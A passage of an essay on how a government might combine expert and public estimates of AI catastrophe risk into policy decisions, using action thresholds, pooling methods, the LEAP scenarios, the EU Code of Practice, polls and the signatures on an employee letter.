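| Action threshold | Linear pool (18.2%) | Median, or threshold vote (10%) | Geometric pool (5.1%) | Event vote (1 to 4 against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Act | Act | Act | Don't act |
| 8% | Act | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| 15% | Act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
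| 30% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

An event vote doesn't depend on the policy, so its result is the same at every threshold. Using it to choose a policy amounts to setting the threshold at 50%. If all five members had a credence of 40%, they would unanimously vote that no catastrophe is coming, even though a policy with a threshold of 3% would have an expected benefit of about 13 times its cost.

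The three estimates lead to different actions only when the threshold is between 5.1% and 18.2%. All three justify the policy if the threshold is below that range, and none does if it is above. An organiser can therefore avoid much argument by working out the threshold first. A reader of Hanania's article on experts and AI doom commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar responses. That is true of any policy with a threshold below 2%, which may include most cheap policies, but a policy with a threshold of 8% would be justified at 17% and not at 2%.

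When the threshold lies between the two pooled estimates, 5.1% and 18.2%, the possible mistakes differ in size. The expected gain from acting is epL − C, which equals eL times the difference between p and the threshold. At a threshold of 8%, a group that does nothing when 18.2% is correct forgoes 10.2% of eL, while a group that acts when 5.1% is correct loses 2.9% of eL. If the group is unsure which pool is right, it should act when the chance that the linear pool is right exceeds 2.9/(2.9 + 10.2), or 22%. At a threshold of 15%, that chance would have to exceed 76%. The organiser therefore needs to judge only whether the chance is high enough, and can leave the dispute over averages unsettled.

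Thresholds also matter when judging pooling methods by their past scores. Tammet and colleagues explain that a proper scoring rule adds up the losses from wrong decisions over all possible thresholds, with different weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those below 1% get only a hundredth of the total weight. The logarithmic penalty gives the range from 0.1% to 1% about as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. It is therefore more relevant to policies against extinction, whose thresholds may be very low. Tammet and colleagues also simulated two sources with independent evidence. Using either average instead of multiplying the odds caused no extra loss at a threshold of 50%, but it did at 20%.

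### Risk with the policy and risk without it

The quantity ep in the rule is the difference between the risk without the policy and the risk with it. The rule can therefore also be written as

(risk without the policy) − (risk with the policy) > C/L.

A single probability doesn't give this difference. Saeri and colleagues come closer, because the experts in their Delphi study estimated each risk both under business as usual and under "pragmatic mitigations". The table shows the mean probabilities of catastrophe by late 2030 for four of the 24 risks.

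| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 points |

Power centralization has a higher probability than competitive dynamics in both columns, but the experts expected mitigations to reduce it less. If both risks cost the same to tackle and would cause equal losses, a government that could afford to tackle only one would do better to choose competitive dynamics, even though a ranking by probability would put power centralization first.

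These reductions don't show whether any particular law is worth passing. The experts read only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages of measures. So there is no C to compare with the reductions, and calling the efforts "cost-effective" assumes they are worth their cost, which is what a government would be trying to find out. The risks with the highest starting probabilities also had the most room to fall.

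Most surveys, like those of AI Impacts, leave respondents to make their own assumptions about what governments will do. Another reader of Hanania's article pointed out that forecasters who aren't very worried may be predicting that regulation will prevent a disaster, in which case their low estimates are no argument against regulating. The Forecasting Research Institute found some support for this in the ninth wave of LEAP. Some forecasters wrote that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034.

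An overall risk estimate can mislead policymakers if it already accounts for what they are likely to do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 20% if governments don't restrict AI and 4% if they do, and that there is a 75% chance they will. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20%, or 8%. If the action threshold for restrictions is 15%, a minister who compares it with her 8% will reject them. But he should compare it with 20%, the risk without restrictions, and she would have advised adopting them. Rejecting them also makes her 8% out of date, because it assumed they would probably be adopted.

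### What the LEAP scenarios can and can't tell a government

In the wave that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, which the institute describes as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. These figures don't support the conclusion that slowing AI down would remove 8 percentage points of risk.

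One reason is that the institute's "fivefold" appears to come from comparing the two medians, and the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median of the differences. Three invented forecasters have the same medians as LEAP's experts.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| Forecaster 2 | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Forecaster 3 | 12% | 13% | 1 point |
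| Median | 2% | 10% | 1 point |
| Mean | 5% | 8.7% | 3.7 points |

The medians rise from 2% to 10%, but the typical forecaster thinks rapid progress adds only one percentage point. The medians come from different people, Forecaster 2 in one column and Forecaster 1 in the other. Means don't have this problem, because the mean of the differences always equals the difference between the means. An organiser who prefers medians can avoid it by calculating each forecaster's difference first and then taking the median.

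The institute did this for a related question. It divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes. Among experts, the median share attributed to AI was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. The 67% figure happens to match the ratio of the medians, which were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause. Medians also don't allow us to calculate the total risk under slow progress by dividing 2% by 30%.

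Even if every expert had given exactly 2% for slow AI progress and 10% for rapid progress, a government couldn't tell from those numbers how much risk a policy would leave, because the scenarios aren't policies. Progress could be slow because researchers run out of ideas, because a war disrupts the supply of chips, or because governments have imposed strict rules, and an expert's 2% covers all of these cases. A law that holds back companies while researchers keep finding new ideas might leave more than 2% risk, and a treaty that also improved safety research might leave less. If experts expect rapid progress mostly in worlds where governments do little about safety, part of the 10% reflects that inaction rather than speed.

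A policy would also change only the chances of each scenario. Suppose there are only two scenarios, and one forecaster puts the risk at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under the other. If a treaty lowered the probability of rapid progress from 40% to 30% and had no other effect, her overall risk would fall from 5.2% to 4.4%. That is 0.8 points, a tenth of the gap between the scenarios. LEAP's published figures on the scenarios can't supply such probabilities, because they are predicted shares of panelists. The survey also did not cover the downsides of a policy. A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI, which the institute plans to ask about in the next wave.

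### Risk levels in regulation and company frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to making developers compare a risk estimate with a limit. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories identify a model's serious risks, estimate them, compare them with criteria for acceptable risk, and then decide whether to go on developing or selling the model. If a risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again.

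CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider may choose the level of risk it accepts, but must fix its risk tiers in advance, in measurable terms based on what the model can do. It can't then relax them when it wants to release a model. Signatories also have to justify their criteria. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may use pooled opinions, such as aggregate forecasts and surveys, to make these estimates, which concern the timing of capabilities and not the probability of a catastrophe.

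If each company sets its own limit, a government could face a high total risk even though every company could honestly call its own risk low. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each released one model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 14%.

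Companies' own safety frameworks, many of which stem from commitments that 16 AI developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, rarely contain a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds in these frameworks as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Companies usually set a capability threshold, a level of performance at which they must add safeguards or stop. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon identifies the right danger but doesn't specify how much help is too much. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and the company can't reduce that risk.

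A word like "uniquely" makes the answer depend on what else is available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline. It also reports that they choose different baselines. A difference in risk is the right kind of quantity for a decision, as in the rule above. But if each company's baseline includes its rivals' latest models, each can find that its own model adds almost no risk while the total risk keeps growing.

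Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year at that limit would have such a failure about once a century. Engineers can support a number like this with tests of parts and records of millions of flights. An OECD.AI article also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against the analogy and reports the difficulties that participants saw in setting similar limits for advanced AI.

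In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an early proposal for combining the two kinds of limit, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wanted companies to state how much risk is too much and use that figure when setting capability thresholds. They thought the figure should inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are unreliable. That still seems sensible, since testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen is far easier than testing whether it raises the risk of a catastrophe by 1%. But a capability threshold without a risk level behind it is hard to criticise, because nobody knows what it is meant to achieve. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly favours tiers based on expected harm, arguing that naming an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will take.

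So far nobody has shown which numbers would be right. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper that Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote with OECD staff, describes the choice of specific thresholds as an open question. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years intolerable, but they call their own 10% line a reference level, not an objective threshold.

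A fixed limit on acceptable risk also differs from an action threshold, because a limit of 1% stays the same regardless of a policy's cost or effectiveness. The limit works well as a warning that the government should look for a response, but the choice among policies still depends on what each one costs and how much risk it removes.

### When one number hides the spread

A common objection to pooled estimates is that they conceal how much people disagree. For example, no single figure could convey the gap between the concerned and the sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. But this disagreement doesn't always matter for the decision. If one member of the invented panel has the right picture of AI and nobody knows who, the probability of catastrophe is 18.2%, and the expected loss is the same as for a group whose members all say 18.2%. A government that has to make a final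 decision today has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

The spread does matter if the government can learn more before deciding. For a policy with a threshold of 8%, acting now has an expected gain of 18.2 − 8, or 10.2% of eL. If research could reveal which panel member is right, the government would act only if that member was C, D or E, and the expected gain would be (2 + 17 + 47)/5, or 13.2% of eL. The research is therefore worth 3% of eL, minus whatever protection the government loses while it waits. The same research would be worth nothing in the group that agrees on 18.2%, because there is no disagreement to resolve. Quick answers seem unlikely, since the best short-term questions in the adversarial collaboration would have closed only a small part of the gap.

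Some philosophers would not pool the credences into one number. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss models in which the group's opinion is a range, so members with credences of 20% and 40% have a collective opinion of 20% to 40%. For the invented panel, the range is 0.1% to 55%. This describes the disagreement accurately, but a government then needs a rule for acting on a range.

The most cautious rule is to give a verdict only if every probability in the range leads to the same action. With the panel's range, this rule gives no verdict at thresholds of 3%, 8%, 15% or 30%. Narrowing the range to the credences of B, C and D, from 1% to 25%, settles only the 30% threshold. So a range gives clear guidance on policies with extremely low or extremely high thresholds, but little on those in dispute.

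A government could instead prepare for the worst case by comparing the highest expected loss each option could have, given the range. That loss is always at the top end of the range, so the government would act whenever the threshold is below 55%. Member E's estimate alone would then determine the answer to every question in the table.

A milder rule minimises the largest possible regret, the gap between an option's expected loss and that of the best option. At a threshold of 8%, the largest regret from acting is 7.9% of eL, if the probability is 0.1%. The largest regret from doing nothing is 47% of eL, if the probability is 55%, so under this rule the government should act. The two regrets are equal at a threshold of about 27.6%, halfway between the ends of the probability range, so the government should act at thresholds of 3%, 8% and 15% but not at 30%.

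In effect, the worst-case rule sets the panel's probability at 55% and the regret rule sets it at 27.6%. For a choice between adopting one policy and doing nothing, any sensible rule that always gives an answer has a cutoff like this, because at some cost the policy stops being worthwhile. A group that uses a range therefore still has to choose a number. Using a range also makes the result depend entirely on the two most extreme members, whereas the linear pool uses every member's estimate.

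The range can also be too narrow. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts haven't thought of many of the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, which can then be assigned probabilities. If they are right, the panel's range of 0.1% to 55% reflects only the scenarios its five members have thought of, which is a good reason to distrust a rule that relies on the ends of the range.

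Looking for other policies is often better. Suppose a slowdown of AI development costs 4% of L and removes half the risk, so its threshold is 8%. Suppose also that compulsory outside testing of models costs 0.1% of L and removes 30% of the risk. The table shows the total expected loss, including the cost of the policy, as a percentage of L. All the figures are invented.

| | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% | Risk is 25% |
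|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Testing | 0.8 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| Slowdown | 4.5 | 9.0 | 16.5 |

Testing is the best option if the risk is 1% or 10%, and at 25% it is only 1.1 points worse than the slowdown. At worst, the slowdown is 3.7 points below the best option, and doing nothing is 8.5 points below it. A government that chose testing would do reasonably well across this range without deciding whose estimate is right.

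Comparing the slowdown with testing also raises its threshold. Against doing nothing, the slowdown is worth adopting at probabilities above 8%, and the panel's linear and geometric pools fall on opposite sides of that figure. Against testing, it costs an extra 3.9% of L and removes only an extra 20% of the risk, so its threshold rises to 19.5%. The linear pool, the median and the geometric pool are all below that, and testing has the lowest expected loss at all three. The members at the extremes would still object. At A's credence of 0.1%, doing nothing has a slightly lower expected loss than testing, and at E's 55%, the slowdown has an expected loss of 31.5% of L, against 38.6% for testing.

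## Voting on the policy itself

A government could skip the calculation and put the policy to a vote. A member who follows the rule for action thresholds votes yes when her credence is above her own threshold, which depends on how bad she thinks the catastrophe would be, what the policy would cost and how much it would help. The count doesn't show these thresholds, which can differ between members, whereas the motion in a threshold vote sets the same threshold for everybody.

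Suppose the invented panel votes on slowing AI development, and the members have the following thresholds.

| Member | Credence | Action threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.05% | Yes |
| B | 1% | 5% | No |
| C | 10% | 8% | Yes |
| D | 25% | 30% | No |
| E | 55% | 60% | No |

The motion fails 2 to 3. A has the lowest credence but votes yes because she also counts the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born. D and E vote no because they doubt that a slowdown would remove much of the risk. E thinks the catastrophe more likely than not, so the result does not show that most of the panel sees little danger. If everyone had used a threshold of 8%, the motion would have passed 3 to 2 on the same credences.

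Jury theorems don't help here unless the voters have the same values, because two members who value the future differently can vote in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

Some votes depend almost entirely on whether the voter thinks the policy would work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official's reason for not pausing: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone who believes this can think a catastrophe is likely and still vote against a pause.

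### The October 2026 poll of researchers

Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Of those polled, 39.2% wanted to slow the pace of the most advanced AI, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages fit 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102, which leaves 20 who gave some other answer.

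Playtech's headline reports that almost 40% of researchers are calling for a slowdown. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, in the French business magazine Alliancy, reports that more than one in two want to ease off, which combines those who want a slowdown with those who want a suspension. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) also combines the two groups. Both figures are accurate. Adding the groups makes sense if the question is whether AI should move more slowly than now, since people who want a suspension presumably prefer a slower pace to the current one. But only 16 people asked for a suspension, so the poll is no evidence of majority support for one.

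The combined majority is also narrow. It is 56 of 102 people, and it would disappear if five of them had answered differently. Even a random sample of 102 researchers would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points.

The same researchers also answered questions about risk, and their answers don't fully match the vote. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That is less than half, while 55% wanted a slower pace or a suspension, so at least 5% of respondents wanted AI to slow down without putting the risk that high. The true share could be far larger. If 42% put the risk at 10% or more, for example, the totals would be consistent with all of them opposing a slowdown. That is hard to believe, but only a breakdown of the policy answers by risk estimate could rule it out.

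Nearly half of the respondents (48.5%) expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected a bad one. At least a quarter of respondents therefore wanted a slower pace or a suspension without expecting a bad outcome. These views are consistent, since a person can expect things to go well and still have an action threshold of 5%. Some of these respondents may not have been thinking of a catastrophe. When asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of all respondents chose human misuse, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

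In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% favoured a slower pace. Support for a slowdown may have jumped after the incidents of summer 2026, but AI Impacts also asked a different question, namely which pace would make respondents most optimistic, and surveyed a different and much larger group. Wording affects answers about policies as much as answers about probabilities. In a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% favoured pushing ahead. Someone content with the current pace could easily have sided with the four in ten.

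### A letter with more than a thousand signatures

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported this as a call for the government to slow the pace, but the signatories had asked for the means to slow AI down later, if that becomes necessary.

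The two requests have very different action thresholds. Suppose developing the tools would cost 0.005% as much as the catastrophe and would remove a tenth of the risk on average, allowing for the chance that nobody ever uses them. The threshold is then 0.05%, and all five members of the invented panel would sign. If the threshold for a slowdown is 8% for every member, only C, D and E would support it. A reader who counted the signatures as votes for a slowdown would report unanimous support, although the panel was split 3 to 2.

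The signatories' comments show that people signed with different views of the risk. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on 28 July with 1,134 signatures and 70 comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes so. David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every future he can see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely. The signatories also disagree about whether slowing down could do harm. Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose from slowing down collectively, while Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

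A letter also doesn't record opposition. Those who didn't sign may have opposed it, missed it or worried about their employer, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. That total is a lower bound on support among the companies' staff, but it doesn't show what percentage were for or against.

### Public polls

In a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries about AI. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 45% and 51% in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue. Between 55% and 65% rated the risk that AI will destroy humanity as at least moderate.

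SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Their reasons may have been like those of Donald Trump's voters, 44% of whom wanted a pause and 40% of whom wanted to continue. Almost half of his voters said that the US shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead means taking risks. A person who holds this view will have a high action threshold, whatever she thinks the probability of extinction is.

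Each option in the poll combined a policy with a reason. People could choose to pause because AI is already "good enough" or carry on because more powerful AI would bring great benefits. Someone who fears AI but thinks today's systems are poor had no suitable option. The risk question had a similar weakness, because one person's "moderate" may mean 1% and another's 30%.

### When everybody votes no and the average says yes

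In a vote on the policy itself, each member judges the policy by her own credence and values. If an organiser instead pools credences and values separately, the result can favour a policy that every member opposes.

Suppose two members consider a policy that would remove the whole risk. The first has a 30% credence in the catastrophe and thinks it would be twice as bad as the policy's cost. Her expected loss without the policy is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 times the cost, so she votes no. The second has a 2% credence and thinks the catastrophe would be 40 times as bad as the cost. His expected loss is 0.8 times the cost, so he also votes no. If the organiser averages their credences (16%) and their estimates of the loss from a catastrophe (21 times the cost), the expected loss is 0.16 × 21, or about 3.4 times the cost. On that calculation, the group should adopt the policy even though both members voted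 against it.

The 3.4 is also the average of the four ways to combine one member's credence with one member's loss.

| | Loss is 2 times the cost | Loss is 40 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 30% | 0.6 | 12 |
| Credence 2% | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Nine tenths of the total comes from the 12, which combines the first member's credence with the second member's loss, although neither member believes in that combination.

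In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied groups that pool beliefs and values separately and then choose the option with the best expected result. They proved that no such procedure can always respect unanimous preferences between options, keep any probabilities that everyone agrees on, and avoid making one member a dictator. The philosopher Philippe Mongin obtained a related result in 1995 without assuming separate pooling. If a group ranks its options by expected value and follows its members' unanimous rankings, and the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, it can only copy one member's rankings. Even copying one member does not satisfy a slightly stronger version of the unanimity requirement.

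One alternative is to average the members' thresholds instead of their losses. The thresholds are 50% and 2.5%, with a mean of 26%. The mean credence of 16% is below that, so the group votes no, as both members do. But this changes the unit of measurement, because averaging the losses of 2 and 40 treats the policy's cost as equally bad for both members, while averaging the thresholds treats the catastrophe as equally bad for both. The members' answers don't show which is right.

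The escape also fails for other choices. Suppose one member has a credence of 30% and thinks the policy's cost is 2.5% as bad as the catastrophe, while another has a credence of 2% and thinks the cost is 50% as bad. The group can choose a standby plan that prevents the catastrophe and incurs the cost only if the danger proves real. Its expected loss, as a share of the catastrophe, is 0.75% for the first member and 1% for the second. The alternative costs nothing but leaves a known 2% chance of catastrophe, so both members prefer the standby plan. But if the group uses their average credence of 16% and average cost of 26%, the plan's expected loss is 4.2%, and the group chooses the alternative.

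Mongin later argued that unanimity deserves no respect when it is spurious, meaning that people agree on an action only because their disagreements about facts and about values happen to cancel out. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, David Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each thinks he will probably win. They can't both be right, so their willingness is a poor reason to let them fight. The three economists therefore require a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, which is the linear pool, and its values a weighted sum of theirs.

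The two members who voted no fit this description. If they came to share any credence between 2.5% and 50%, he would vote yes and she would still vote no. Their agreement depends on a factual disagreement that better evidence might remove, and it hides a conflict about values.

That weakens the objection to the averaged answer but does not show that the answer is right. A government that adopted the policy would have to tell two people who both oppose it that their combined opinions support it, and that conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. A better response is to tell the members why they agree, let them discuss the evidence and vote again. If they still vote no, overruling them is much harder to justify.

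### Members who exaggerate

Separate pooling also gives members a reason to misreport their credences. If E says 100% instead of 55%, the panel's mean rises to 27.2%, and a policy with a threshold of 20% goes from rejected to justified. The geometric pool rises to 100%, because a credence of 100% has infinite odds. Even if the organiser refused answers above 99%, the geometric pool would rise from 5.1% to 11.5%. The median stays at 10%.

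Suppose each member wants the published mean to be as close as possible to her own credence, and they all adjust their answers until nobody can gain by changing hers. A, B and C say 0% because the mean is above their credences, and E says 100% because it is below hers. D says 25%, which brings the mean to the 25% she wants, instead of 18.2%. The list of answers then makes a panel with a broad spread of views look like three members who rule out catastrophe, one who gives it a 25% chance and one who is certain of it.

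With the median, E has no reason to misreport. A higher answer changes nothing, and an answer below 10% could only move the result further from her view. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin studied which rules never reward a false report, assuming that each member has a preferred result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. He also required that a rule depend only on the preferred results, treat members alike, and never give a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. The only rules that meet these conditions take the median of the members' answers combined with fixed numbers, with one fewer fixed number than there are members.

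With five members, the organiser adds four fixed numbers to the members' answers and takes the median of all nine. Two zeros and two 100s cancel out and give the ordinary median. One zero and three 100s give the second-highest answer, which is 25% on the panel. This is the same as passing "at least t" whenever at least two of the five members vote for it. An organiser who thinks missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm can therefore use a more cautious rule without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate, provided the organiser chooses the rule before seeing the answers.

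The guarantee only makes members report the result they want the group to announce, which need not be their credence. An employee who wants ministers to leave her company alone may want the group to publish 1% while privately believing the risk is 20%. No way of combining the answers can detect this, and penalties based on outcomes can't correct it when the outcome is extinction. Suspicion of this kind is common. In the US part of the September poll, only about half of the respondents said that the AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe their warnings.

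In a policy vote between two options, nobody has a reason to misstate her choice, because voting against the option she prefers can only help the other one. With three or more options, voters can have such a reason. For example, a researcher who wanted a suspension might have voted for a slowdown if the most popular option were going to become law and she feared that the current pace would win.

### Who should estimate and who should decide

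Governments can arrange these judgments in three ways. They can hold a vote on the policy, ask experts for a probability and let an elected body set the threshold, or have one body both estimate the probability and set the threshold.

| Arrangement | Who judges the risk | Who sets the threshold | Who is accountable for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the policy | Each voter | Each voter | Elected members, if their votes are public; nobody in a poll |
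| Experts estimate, elected body sets the threshold | The experts | The elected body | The elected body |
| One body does both | That body | That body | Whoever appoints the body and can dismiss it |

A vote on the policy is the simplest arrangement because nobody has to come up with a number. A unanimous group gets what it wants, and in a parliament, voters can remove members whose decisions they dislike. But a minister who loses the vote can't tell whether to bring better evidence or a cheaper policy, because the count doesn't show whether opponents doubted the risk or objected to the cost. Elected members may also know little about AI. A vote among researchers would solve that problem, but it would give researchers' values more weight than other people's, and the public couldn't vote out a researcher for setting the wrong threshold for action. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind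 the Delphi study of 272 experts, told MIT Sloan that the people best placed to reduce AI risks are not those most likely to suffer the consequences.

Separating the two jobs gives each question to the people with the best claim to answer it. If the two members who voted no were legislators and accepted a pooled 16% from the experts, one would vote yes and the other no, and they would have to argue openly about how much the catastrophe matters. Dutch flood protection works roughly like this. The law sets a maximum acceptable annual risk of dying in a flood, about 1 in 100,000, and engineers work out how strong the dikes must be. But the engineers have centuries of water-level records, and no panel has anything similar for AI.

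The separation is also hard to maintain. Somebody has to define "catastrophe" before experts can estimate its probability, and deciding whether a permanent dictatorship belongs with a million deaths or a hundred million is a value judgment. Experts also tend to offer a threshold for acceptable risk along with their estimate. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the Delphi study, the study's co-author Neil Thompson said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable, and described the findings as a call to arms. He may well be right, but his opinion on how much risk people should tolerate counts no more than anyone else's.

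Experts and legislators can also manipulate the decision. Experts who know that the threshold is 20% know how far they have to push the mean, and legislators who already know the estimate can choose a threshold that produces the decision they want. The legislature could prevent both by fixing its threshold for each policy while the experts submit their estimates in secret, then publishing the two together. Using the median would also help, since neither D nor E alone could lift it above 10%. Some legislators might still claim that the science left them no choice, but a published threshold makes that excuse harder to believe.

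A single body that does both jobs can act quickly and can see confidential information about unreleased models. It can also weigh a policy's probability, cost and effect together, which helps when the three are hard to separate. Prakash Murugesan of Meta, in his comment on the letter, wants a consortium of scientists, engineers and government leaders accountable to the public to decide on safeguards. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to settle the pace of AI, and adds that the public and policymakers first need information about what the companies are training.

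The danger is that outsiders cannot see which judgment changed. If a regulator approves a model this year that it would have stopped last year, it may have learned that the model is safer or become more willing to take risks. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration spent two months that summer restricting and selectively releasing advanced models "with few rules or transparency". OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities. Even people who agreed with the decision had no threshold to hold the officials to. The problem is worse when the single body is the company that built the model, because it profits from a high threshold.

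A single body can reduce this problem by publishing its probability and its threshold as separate numbers, with reasons for each. Outsiders could then dispute the probability with evidence and the threshold through politics. A regulator that couldn't state the two numbers separately would have trouble explaining any decision, including a decision not to act.
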